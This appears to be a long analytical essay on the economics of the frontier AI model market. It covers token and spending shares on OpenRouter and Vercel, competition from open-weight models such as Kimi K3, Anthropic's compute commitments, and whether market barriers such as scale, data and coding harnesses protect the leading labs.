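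A simpler test gives little support to the claim that rivals cause the decline. An existing version's share falls by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a rival releases a comparable model, and by about 21% in the few four-week periods with no such release. A version also doesn't lose more when the new rival is stronger or more popular. Zhang and colleagues reasonably point out that comparable models arrive more than once every two weeks, so the effects of successive releases overlap. The decline is clear in the data, but because of this overlap, attributing it to rivals depends on the demand model and its assumptions.

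### How revenue can hold steady while share collapses

A version whose share of OpenRouter's market fell by 96% lost less than 96% of its sales, because the market was growing very quickly. Suppose a version earns $10 million a week in a market worth $100 million a week, a 10% share. If the market grows to $1.2 billion a week over the next year and the version still earns $10 million, its share falls to about 0.8%, one-twelfth of what it was.

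Total paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model version's first year. Among versions still on sale at the end of that year, the median one earned only 8% less than it had shortly after launch, or 39% less under an alternative definition of a frontier version.

The median version's revenue held steady because OpenRouter's market grew twelvefold in a year, which few markets do. If it had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78%. With no growth, it would have fallen as fast as its share. A lab that counts on old models to keep earning is therefore counting on rapid market growth to continue.

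### Leaving a version without leaving the lab

Investors own shares in labs, and labs have lasted much better than individual model versions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic had the largest revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, with a share that ranged from one-third to two-thirds, even though all its models from early in that period had long since faded from use.

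This is compatible with rivals taking most of each version's share. A lab loses customers to other labs' newer models, then wins customers back with its next version. Anthropic released eight of the 30 frontier versions between February 2024 and May 2026, and its median release came a week after a rival's frontier release.

When a release puts a developer well ahead of its main competitors, the lead shrinks by about a third in six months and by about three-fifths in a year. The developer's extra revenue showed no measurable decline over that year, though the margin of error is wide. Customers seem to stay with a lab while it keeps releasing good models, even as they leave each model. The revenue figures don't measure how much profit remains after the lab pays for those releases.

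### The labs' shrinking share of tokens

The leading labs have lost share of use despite Anthropic's long lead in revenue. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 but 23% in July 2026, according to Taboga's figures, even though their volume grew nearly fortyfold. Their share was still 62% in January 2026, so almost all of the fall came in the next six months. In that half-year, the four labs' volume nearly tripled, while everyone else's rose more than fifteenfold, from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion tokens a week.

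In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models had reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens, and described roughly 30% as the current equilibrium. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz (2026) put the open-weight share by mid-2026 at 69% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models.

Customers' earlier loyalty to closed models was puzzling. Taboga describes a 2025 study by Nagle and Yue, which found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter from May to September that year, even though open models achieved some 90% of their performance at a fraction of the price. Taboga says closed models cost about six times as much, but the average prices he quotes, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, differ by a factor of eight. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving more work to open models could save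 the world economy about $25 billion a year.

Taboga takes this as evidence that customers were paying for reliability, integration and avoiding migration costs. Those probably mattered, but switching on OpenRouter takes one line of code, and a 10% gap in performance may matter more to customers than it sounds. Under Zhang and colleagues' main estimates, a closed model that costs eight times as much as an open one needs a lead of about half a unit of capability to attract equal use. The best closed model's lead over the best open one fell from 0.76 units in early 2024 to 0.39 in May 2026, dropping below that threshold along the way. This could explain why customers seemed loyal for so long and then moved so suddenly. The calculation is only suggestive, because with a higher estimate of price sensitivity, the lead needed would be far larger than any the closed models had.

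Some customers left altogether. Taboga reports that Lindy, a startup, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### Tokens move before money

A lab can lose most of its share of tokens and still collect most of the money. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs AI Gateway, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens in June 2026 but accounted for just under 4% of spending. The four largest American labs received 95% of spending, and Anthropic alone received 61% while handling 32% of tokens.

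The June figures circulated widely. In August, Swift (2026) cited them in *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher* to advise universities against exclusive AI contracts, adding that "whether the dollars follow is the open question". Some of the dollars did follow in July and August. The July figures in this table come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

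| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of other tokens, compared with open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | About 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | About 8 times |

In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the open-weight share of tokens had passed 70%.

More than 90% of July's growth in the open-weight share of spending came from Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Customers used their new models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, for demanding work and paid over eleven times as much per token as for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek grew to a quarter of all tokens, but its share of spending barely moved. It mostly took work that had never earned the frontier labs much. An open model good enough to sell at a fairly high price is therefore a bigger threat to the frontier labs' revenue than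 the cheapest one.

The four largest labs' share of spending fell from 95% in June to 89% in July, but total spending rose by 37%, so spending on their models still rose by about 28%. Google accounted for most of the four labs' combined decline in share. Anthropic's share rose to 65%, although its tokens cost 4.4 times as much as the average for other labs.

Vercel's gateway values every request at the list price, so its figures overstate the revenue of any lab that gives large discounts. Its June and July open-weight shares also count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI serving their own models, which leaves out open-weight models that customers reach through other hosts. Correcting either problem would probably raise the open-weight share of spending somewhat, but only a very large correction would bring it close to the open-weight share of tokens.

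### How customers spread their work

Many customers use models from several labs at once, so they can leave gradually. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average, and that users of open models showed no loyalty to particular labs. Among teams with substantial use in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix within the month, and three in five changed at least a quarter. By July, 81% of the gateway's tokens ran on models that weren't on it six months earlier.

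A lab with a large share of cheap work can lose it within months. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, and DeepSeek took most of what it lost. Google had been strongest in consumer applications such as personal assistants, where customers can often accept a slightly weaker answer to save money.

The temporary suspension of Claude Fable 5 provided a rough test of customers' loyalty to a frontier model. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later to comply with an American export-control order. When it returned on 1 July, daily volume quickly recovered to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July were new to it. Vercel takes this as a sign that the work returned but came from different customers. That may be too strong, because most teams had not had time to try the model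 before the suspension. The result does suggest that demand for the best model extended beyond a small group of enthusiasts.

Customers also keep using some older models for far longer than twelve weeks. In July, 85% of the additional tokens that customers bought from OpenAI on Vercel's gateway went to GPT-5 Nano, a small model from the previous summer. For simple work, customers may care only that a model is cheap and reliable, so they may have no reason to switch when a more capable one comes out.

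### What OpenRouter can't show

OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so its data are most useful for showing what happens when very little holds a customer back. OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that its annualised revenue was $140 million in July 2026. That revenue comes from a small fee on what customers spend. If the fee averages 5%, customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter, only a little more than Claude Code's revenue run rate that February.

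OpenRouter's data leaves out the labs' own consumer apps. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can change the default model for everyone on the day of a release. The old version's traffic then falls even faster than on OpenRouter, but OpenAI keeps its subscribers. A version's decline in a consumer app is therefore almost useless for estimating how quickly the lab loses customers.

Large companies with negotiated contracts are also missing, and they probably switch more slowly. Zhang and colleagues expect this because such companies have to validate a new model before using it in existing systems. DoorDash, for example, estimates that replacing one embedded model takes up to six months, which would make a twelve-week half-life nearly impossible for a company like that.

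Spending data from a wider range of businesses also suggest slower change. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports figures from Ramp, the corporate card company. Among businesses that buy AI, the share paying for a service that provides access to open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. Over nearly the same months, the four leading labs' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 62% to 23%. Ramp's measure counts businesses rather than dollars, and it misses those that run open models on their own servers, as Airbnb does. Still, the difference is too large for measurement alone to explain.

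Retention, the proportion of a group of customers who are still buying after a given time, measures loyalty more directly than market share does. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter users by when they first used a model, tracked them over time, and found that some early groups stayed much longer than later ones. They suggest that these users had found the first model that could do their particular job, and had little reason to look for another. A model can keep a loyal group like this while its market share collapses, because most of the market's growth comes from newer customers who choose newer models.

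Comparable retention figures for large companies would be a better guide to the labs' future revenue, but the closest substitute here is estimates of what those companies spend. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to figures quoted by kcalhoon. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI for first place. So large companies do change suppliers, but in these estimates most of their spending stayed with three closed labs.

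## Computing capacity as a barrier and a liability

Few companies can afford as much computing capacity as a frontier lab uses, which is one of the better reasons to expect the leading labs to keep their customers. But to get that capacity, the labs sign contracts that oblige them to pay for years, even if those customers leave. Anthropic's commitments passed $900 billion in November 2026, and it can't easily get out of about three-quarters of them.

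### Why size may protect the leaders

A large lab can train bigger models and run more experiments to decide what to train. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, about four times what it spent serving customers. A rival with a tenth of that budget might be able to copy a finished model, but it could test far fewer ideas of its own.

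Scale also lowers a lab's cost per answer. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how a lab spreads the cost of developing a model over more users as output grows. Batching requests makes serving cheaper too. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A chip that works on many requests at once can read the weights once for all of them. Batching matters especially for a model like Kimi K3, which sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so an average expert works on one token in 56. With 56 requests in progress, each expert handles about one token every time the chip reads its weights, compared with about 100 when there are 5,600 requests.

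Idle chips also cost nearly as much as busy ones:

**cost per million tokens = hourly cost / (millions of tokens per hour at full load × share of capacity in use)**

If a server costs $100 an hour and can generate 50 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $2.50 when it is 80% busy and $6.67 when it is 30% busy. A lab with customers in every time zone can keep its chips busier than a small company whose customers all work the same hours. But once a provider has enough traffic to fill its batches, more customers hardly reduce the cost per token. A medium-sized host's cost per token may therefore be almost as low as OpenAI's.

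Large labs can also reserve capacity early, which is cheaper. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. Buying early requires credit that few startups have. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's chips and data centres, much of which lenders arranged before the company's revenue grew rapidly.

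Old chips can be an advantage too. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, estimates that a newcomer buying the latest Nvidia chips in 2026 has a full cost of 17.4 cents per petabyte of data delivered. A company that has already paid off its older H100 chips can cover its running costs at 5.4 cents. It could make money at any price between the two, while the newcomer would lose money. The advantage shrinks where electricity is scarce, because old chips take up power that newer ones would use more efficiently. It also goes mainly to companies that own their chips, such as Google and Amazon, whereas Anthropic rents most of its capacity.

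Size does not separate the leading labs from one another either. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* points out that they have similar capital structures and largely undifferentiated models, and warns of a "commodity trap".

### Sutton's argument about sunk costs

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why some industries have only a few large firms however much they grow. His argument starts from sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Suppose that every firm pays the same sunk cost F to enter, such as the cost of a basic factory. In a standard model of competition, each of N equal firms earns S/N² before paying F, where S is customers' total spending. Firms enter until these earnings only just cover F, so

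**N = √(S / F)**

A market that grows a hundredfold then has room for ten times as many firms.

The outcome is different if customers reward quality and firms can raise it by spending more on research or advertising. In a larger market a lead in quality is worth more, so firms spend more to get one, and the cost of competing rises with the market. Economists call such spending an endogenous sunk cost, because competition determines its size. Suppose that doubling a product's quality, measured by what customers will pay for it, costs 2^β times as much. In a simple version of Sutton's model, the number of firms then satisfies

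**N + 1/N − 2 = β / 2**

Total spending no longer appears in the equation. If β is 3, meaning that doubling quality costs eight times as much, N is about 3.2, so the market has room for three firms whether customers spend $100 billion or $1 trillion.

The three survivors don't necessarily get rich. If customers spend $100 billion, each firm has $33.3 billion in revenue and $11.1 billion left after production costs. Competition pushes it to spend $9.9 billion of that on quality, leaving $1.2 billion, less than 4% of its revenue. Ford and Stern (2011) show that customers may well benefit from this kind of escalation, even though it leaves fewer firms to compete on price. An investor who accepts Sutton's argument therefore has good reason to expect few frontier labs, but rather weak reason to expect them to be very profitable.

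For the argument to apply to AI, customers have to keep rewarding better models. They do on OpenRouter, where more capable models attract far more use at the same price. But customers with routine work may stop caring about further improvements once a model is good enough. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that the price buyers will pay rises less than proportionally with quality, but allows that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative could assume the opposite.

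A firm that outspends its rivals must also win customers by doing so. Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure*, measures this with a parameter called alpha, which is high when outspending rivals on research can greatly increase demand for a firm's product. Alpha depends partly on how well the firm can keep what it learns to itself, which Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj call appropriability. They expect a concentrated AI market anyway, because they think established firms will tightly control the infrastructure that newcomers need.

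Cheap imitation can make entry profitable and leave the leading firms with losses. In the $100 billion example, a fourth firm that spent as much as each of the three leaders would lose money. Suppose instead that it could immediately copy 90% of their quality for $2.0 billion, a fifth of what each leader spent. It would earn $3.6 billion a year before that cost. Each leader's earnings before the cost of quality would fall from $11.1 billion to $7.3 billion, less than the $9.9 billion it spent on quality.

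A delay in copying helps the leading labs. If each generation of models lasts a year and the copy arrives after four months, the imitator still makes a small profit and the leaders still lose money. Copying becomes unprofitable if it takes more than about five months. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions, but the actual lag of three to six months is close to them. Amazon and Nvidia, which profit from selling computing, might publish open models even if copying lost money.

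Forecasts of market concentration have done poorly so far. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) predicted a small number of suppliers of the most advanced models, because these models are expensive to develop and each can serve many industries with minor changes. By late 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* describes fierce price competition in which some labs barely covered their variable costs, but still predicts that rising training costs will push the industry towards concentration.

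### Kimi K3's capacity shortage

In July 2026, Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone who wanted to subscribe. Taboga takes this as direct evidence that a frontier-class model is not enough without the chips to run it.

Moonshot was small for the demand it attracted, with annual recurring revenue of around $300 million in June. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic expects to pay a single supplier, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Each monthly payment would be about ten times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue.

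A rival that cannot serve more customers also puts less pressure on prices. If Moonshot could handle only a tenth of the demand for near-frontier models, other labs could keep charging the remaining customers higher prices.

The leading labs have also run short of computing capacity. Anthropic rationed its service much as Moonshot did, but it had the money to get more capacity. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code for most paying plans and dropped a peak-hours restriction after it secured capacity from SpaceX.

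### What it takes to host an open model

Moonshot's shortage protects other labs only while nobody else serves K3. Once the weights were released, any cloud company with enough chips could offer the model. Taboga notes that the price of an open-weight model depends on the cost of renting chips, since no single seller controls it.

K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each, with some risk to quality. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a host needs at least 35 of them for the one-byte version and 18 for the compressed one. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, which reduces those minimums to 10 and 5.

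These minimums leave no room for the working record a model keeps of each conversation in progress, which can be long because K3 accepts up to a million tokens at a time. A host also needs fast connections between chips, software that groups requests into batches, enough customers to fill those batches, and spare machines for failures. Semafor's estimate of several million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the most capable version of K3 is therefore more realistic than the cost of five chips. Most customers can't afford that much, but a cloud company easily can.

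Hosting took time to arrive, and the largest cloud companies' main model services did not support K3 at first. But open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway more than doubled between June and October. Suppliers evidently found a lot of capacity for these models, although much of it served models smaller than K3.

Limited computing capacity can stop a lab like Moonshot from serving the whole market itself. But it gives competitors much less protection if the lab gives its weights to companies that already own data centres, including some of Anthropic's suppliers.

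### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Journalists have published different totals for Anthropic's commitments because they used different versions of its prospectus and counted different things. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relays a Reuters report on a draft that put the total at $518 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in the first public version. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Mowshowitz count roughly $800 billion in the same version. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) give the totals from two later amendments.

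| Published in 2026 | Total | What it counts | Share that is hard to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | $518 billion | Deals with six partners in the draft prospectus | About 80% |
| 27 October | $630 billion | Seven service agreements and equipment leases | 70% |
| 28 October | About $800 billion | Probably the same deals plus estimated payments for later chips | Not given |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | All signed purchase commitments and leases, including some facilities not yet open | About 76% |
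| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same categories, updated | Not given |

Between the draft and the public prospectus, the deals with Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI grew by about $53 billion. Most of the remaining increase probably came from smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in cloud purchases. Adding $161 billion in leases for Google's TPU chips through Broadcom gives $636 billion, close to Tully's figure.

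The increase to $800 billion probably comes from a further agreement to buy TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimated that the agreement would cost $125–150 billion, which would bring Tully's total to $755–780 billion. The November totals exclude such estimates, which had grown to $150–175 billion. Including them would put the total above $1 trillion.

The 76% in the table excludes $213.8 billion in agreements that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that depend on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. Under the remaining agreements, Anthropic must spend a minimum with Google, Amazon and Microsoft regardless of how much capacity it uses. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the total of these minimums at $276.2 billion. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end one of these agreements only if the supplier seriously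 breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, although it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can end the agreements between them, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after early 2027, so Anthropic could lose that capacity when it needs it most.

Much of the money is not due for years. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects to incur a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which averages about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue would be only about $68 billion a year, so revenue has to keep growing quickly. Anthropic has some time because it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Parekh.

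Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than it has committed to pay suppliers. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, less than a sixth of what it must pay suppliers in the year from October. It has been offering lower token prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. These contracts make revenue safer but reduce the price in the profit equation.

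Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that Anthropic must order its computing capacity long before it can tell what its sales will be. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. That is sensible, but how well it protects the company depends on the accuracy of the forecast, and nobody has much experience forecasting a company that grows this fast.

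OpenAI's commitments reportedly total about $750 billion. Outsiders cannot similarly calculate how much of that it could cancel until it publishes a prospectus for its share offering, which Parekh expects in 2027.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing capacity to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models. They also compete with it, Google with Gemini and Amazon with Ergo. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first, or learn about its business in ways that help them compete.

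*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a similar conflict, in which a supplier serves rivals from the same infrastructure as its own products. Without refusing service or raising its price, the supplier can make a rival's service slower or less reliable, which is hard to prove afterwards. Owning shares in the rival gives the supplier some reason to treat it fairly, but perhaps not much. Google's agreement limits its stake in Anthropic to 14.99% unless Google waives the limit, so Google would bear at most about 15 cents of each dollar that it cost Anthropic's shareholders. Google probably has a stronger reason to treat Anthropic fairly in the contract under which Anthropic owes it at least $121.3 billion.

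Critics of such deals worry that the money goes in a circle. A supplier invests in a lab, the lab spends the money on the supplier's chips, and the supplier reports a sale. In 2026 Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more. The full amount would cover only about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google. Amazon's $5.0 billion investment and its offer of up to $15 billion more would cover 18% of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon. Most of the money for these payments therefore has to come from customers or other investors. Those investors include the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which Anthropic lists as participants in a recent funding round.

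The additional money also comes with conditions. Some of Google's financing depends on revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has met in the past, and Google can delay that part if Anthropic misses them. Amazon releases its money as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If cheap models reduced Anthropic's revenue, some of this financing could be delayed when Anthropic needed it most, because its minimum payments would stay the same.

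Suppliers share the risk. Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of roughly $35 billion in debt for TPU systems if Anthropic stops paying, according to Epoch AI. A supplier in that position has good reason to renegotiate rather than push a struggling customer into bankruptcy, so the commitments may be somewhat more flexible than the contracts suggest.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on any one supplier of computing capacity. It has built software that spreads work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also started a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the buildings and power for data centres dedicated to Anthropic and lease it the capacity. This gives its competitors less control over its computing, but the leases add to its fixed costs.

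### A price cut when compute is a fixed cost

Suppose a lab has revenue of 100 and owes 50 for computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. This is close to Anthropic's position in the second quarter of 2026, when it spent 48 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. The lab has 50 left for staff, marketing and profit. Competition then forces it to cut prices by 30%.

| Case | Revenue | Compute cost | Left for everything else |
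|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Volume unchanged | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Volume up by half, using spare capacity | 105 | 50 | 55 |
| Volume up by half, extra capacity at the contract price | 105 | 75 | 30 |
| Volume up by half, extra capacity at 1.5 times the contract price | 105 | 87.5 | 17.5 |

If a lab spends half its revenue on computing capacity, a 30% price cut with no change in volume reduces what is left by 60%. If volume rises by half and the lab has enough spare capacity, it ends up slightly better off than before. A lab that has bought too much capacity therefore has a strong reason to cut prices, since extra customers cost it almost nothing to serve. If several labs are in that position, they can start a price war even without competition from open-weight models.

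If the lab has no spare capacity and must buy more at short notice, growth may not help. If the extra capacity costs 1.5 times the contract price, the lab has less money left than if volume had not grown.

Volume also has to respond strongly. For a 30% price cut to raise volume by half, the price elasticity of demand has to be about 1.14. That is within the range of estimates from OpenRouter, but above the 0.87 that Zhang and colleagues found when labs changed the prices of their own models. At 0.87, volume would rise by 36% and revenue would fall to about 95. A lab with spare capacity would have 45 left instead of 50.

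A lab that keeps its prices but loses 30% of its usage also has 20 left, compared with 35 if it could cancel capacity in proportion. It could use the idle chips for research, which might improve its next model, or rent them to others. But customers may be leaving because computing has become cheap and plentiful, in which case the rent would be low.

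## Data, products and distribution as barriers

A customer who pays for ChatGPT or Claude Code gets much more than a set of weights. Taboga bases his case for the leading American labs on this point. He lists five things that surround the model in a finished service:

- a harness, such as the one in Claude Code
- tools that the model can use, such as a web browser or a company's database
- search systems that find current or private information for the model
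- chips and networks that deliver answers quickly and reliably
- commitments about uptime, security, data handling and support

A lab that publishes its model's weights keeps its data, products and distribution. These are complementary assets, which a company needs in addition to the model to earn money from it. Taboga concludes that open-weight models shift profits within the AI industry rather than eliminate them.

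Search is one such barrier. A model's training data doesn't include today's share prices or a regulation that changed last week, so to answer questions about them, a service has to find the right document and put it in the model's input. That takes an index of the web, a way to rank the results, and computers that can search the index while the user waits. Google has had these for decades, but a company that downloads Kimi K3 has to build them or pay someone else for them.

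A complementary asset protects a lab's profit only if the lab owns it and competitors can't easily buy or build their own. Several of the assets on Taboga's list don't meet both conditions, at least for an independent lab such as Anthropic. Taboga also says the assembled service has a higher profit margin than the model, but gives no figures.

### Thompson's cost argument

Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, published his analysis days after Kimi K3 appeared. He is also optimistic about the frontier labs, but mainly because of their costs. Downloading a model saves the cost of developing it but not the cost of serving it, which Thompson thinks should be measured per correct answer, not per token. For many tasks, such as building a simple database application, several models will soon do equally well. Thompson expects these tasks to become a commodity market like oil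 or copper, in which everyone charges the same price and the lowest-cost producers make the profits.

His example has three suppliers that can each produce 10 units, and customers who will buy 25 units at $20 each.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 |

Supplier C earns nothing to put towards its research or debts and eventually goes bankrupt. Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic resemble supplier A. They reach each level of capability months before their competitors, and use that time and their own best models to make it cheaper to serve. He doubts that Chinese models cost less to serve, and thinks they look cheap only because a chip shortage lets the American labs charge far more than they could if supply met demand.

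OpenAI's ability to sell GPT-6 Luna for less than DeepSeek's off-peak rate fits this argument. But Thompson gives no serving costs for any lab, and his example can also show what a low-cost supplier loses when the shortage ends. Suppose that A and B expand to 15 units each, enough to meet all the demand at $15, which is B's cost. The price falls to $15 and C leaves the market. A sells 50% more units, but its profit drops from $100 to $75, and it has to pay for its research out of that. A's profit now depends on how far its costs are below B's, and that gap may be small if B is a cloud company that makes its own chips and runs an open-weight model.

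Thompson expects growth to make up for lower prices. He thinks the labs' fear of Chinese models dates from a time when training took more chips than serving customers did, so labs needed high prices to pay for the next model. Now that people use agents, he expects revenue from serving to grow much faster than training costs. He also argues that AI won't become a perfect commodity, because labs learn from their users and people get attached to the product they started with.

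### What labs learn from their users

Every AI provider can collect conversations, corrections and signs of whether the customer was satisfied, and use them to train its models. If a user asks for a second answer and keeps it, the lab can train the model to prefer answers like the second to answers like the first. A coding agent can record whether the programmer kept its changes and whether the code then passed its tests, and the lab can use these results as a score for reinforcement learning. Complaints also show the lab which tasks to add to its training. Taboga points out that these data are a by-product of serving customers and that rivals can't easily buy them.

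Business customers' data may be the most useful, but labs have promised not to train on much of it. Under the standard terms they published in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on business customers' data by default, but could train on consumers' chats unless the user opted out. Taboga counts Anthropic's records of how companies use its models as one of the lab's advantages, but terms like these would keep most of the content of those records out of training. Anthropic could still learn from these customers indirectly, for instance by asking them what goes wrong.

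Neither Taboga nor Thompson measures how much usage data improves a model. ProPakistani (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that as use of ChatGPT grows, people notice faster responses, greater reliability and stronger safety systems. Most of these are engineering improvements that OpenAI could have funded with its extra revenue, without learning anything from the conversations.

A very large user base probably adds little useful data on common requests. With 10,000 comparisons, a lab can estimate the share of people who prefer one answer over another to within about one percentage point. A million comparisons would narrow that to a tenth of a point, which is seldom worth much. Size matters more for rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations turns up about 10,000 times in a billion, but only about ten times in a million.

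Other evidence suggests that consumer data doesn't decide who makes the best model for professional work. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, yet Claude Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-6 Astra on business tasks that Amazon kept private. Moonshot AI came within months of the frontier even though Chinese labs had few customers until recently, but Moonshot may have gained some of the benefit of Claude's data through distillation.

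Customers can also keep the data to themselves. Thompson thinks this is why Microsoft is keen to help companies run their own models, which is much more practical if good open-weight models exist. Frontier labs don't learn what Airbnb learns from the guests and hosts who use its customised Qwen assistant.

Some companies own data unrelated to chatbots. Taboga lists Google's web index and YouTube, Meta's social networks, and xAI's access to posts on X and to data from Cursor's programmers. Alibaba and Tencent have similar collections in China. These collections are harder to copy than a chat log, but nearly all of them belong to large technology companies, and Anthropic has nothing comparable.

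### Coding agents and the harness

A programmer who adopts Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex has to give it permission to read and change files, supply passwords for other systems, and add it to the automated checks that run whenever someone changes the code. Teams also write prompts and tests to suit how one model behaves. Taboga counts all this work as a switching cost. Thompson finds users of both products quite reluctant to switch and expects people without technical training to be even more so.

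In *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) makes the strongest claim for this advantage. He puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%, and argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within months while a deeply embedded tool remains costly to remove. He wrote in June, before Anthropic published its prospectus, and had to estimate customer retention.

However, customers can keep the harness and replace the model. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026) describes using OpenRouter to send requests from an existing Claude Code setup to Kimi K3. K3 felt slow at first, but it handled files, edits and tools well enough that within about an hour the writer had forgotten which model was running. The session's 115 requests cost $7.18. At Anthropic's list prices, the same tokens would have cost about $11.96 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $23.92 with Fable 5.

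This was one person's trial, and the savings are a rough estimate because the other models might have used more or fewer tokens. The writer still preferred Opus for difficult work because it was better at stopping at the right point and less likely to do things nobody had asked for. But the permissions, passwords and habits that Taboga describes make it harder to leave Claude Code, and the writer used other models without leaving it. The writer stayed with Anthropic's product, as Thompson suggests users will, but paid other companies for the tokens.

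Anthropic could make Claude Code work only with Claude, but some programmers would then move to a harness that accepts any model. Its subscriptions probably do more to keep customers than the software does. A heavy user can get far more usage from a flat monthly fee than the same money would buy at list prices, as Telnyx found when it lost that option. This discount encourages customers to keep using Claude Code with Claude, but Anthropic bears the cost.

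Claude Code was also a fairly small part of Anthropic's business in February 2026, when its $2.5 billion run rate was about 18% of the $14 billion that Rolfes gives for the whole company. Anthropic's largest source of revenue is sales by the token. Many of the customers who buy this way, such as Cursor, own the harness themselves, so they can change models without their users having to learn anything new.

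Labs can also make their models harder to compare. Taboga notes that they sell families of models, so a rival that matches the flagship has not matched the fast or cheap versions. Models also differ in whether they accept images or speech, how cautious they are, and how they write. A company that has tuned its customer service around Claude's tone may not want to switch to another model with the same test scores. But such preferences seem unlikely to outweigh very large price differences. One programmer Taboga cites estimated that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

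### Who reaches the customers

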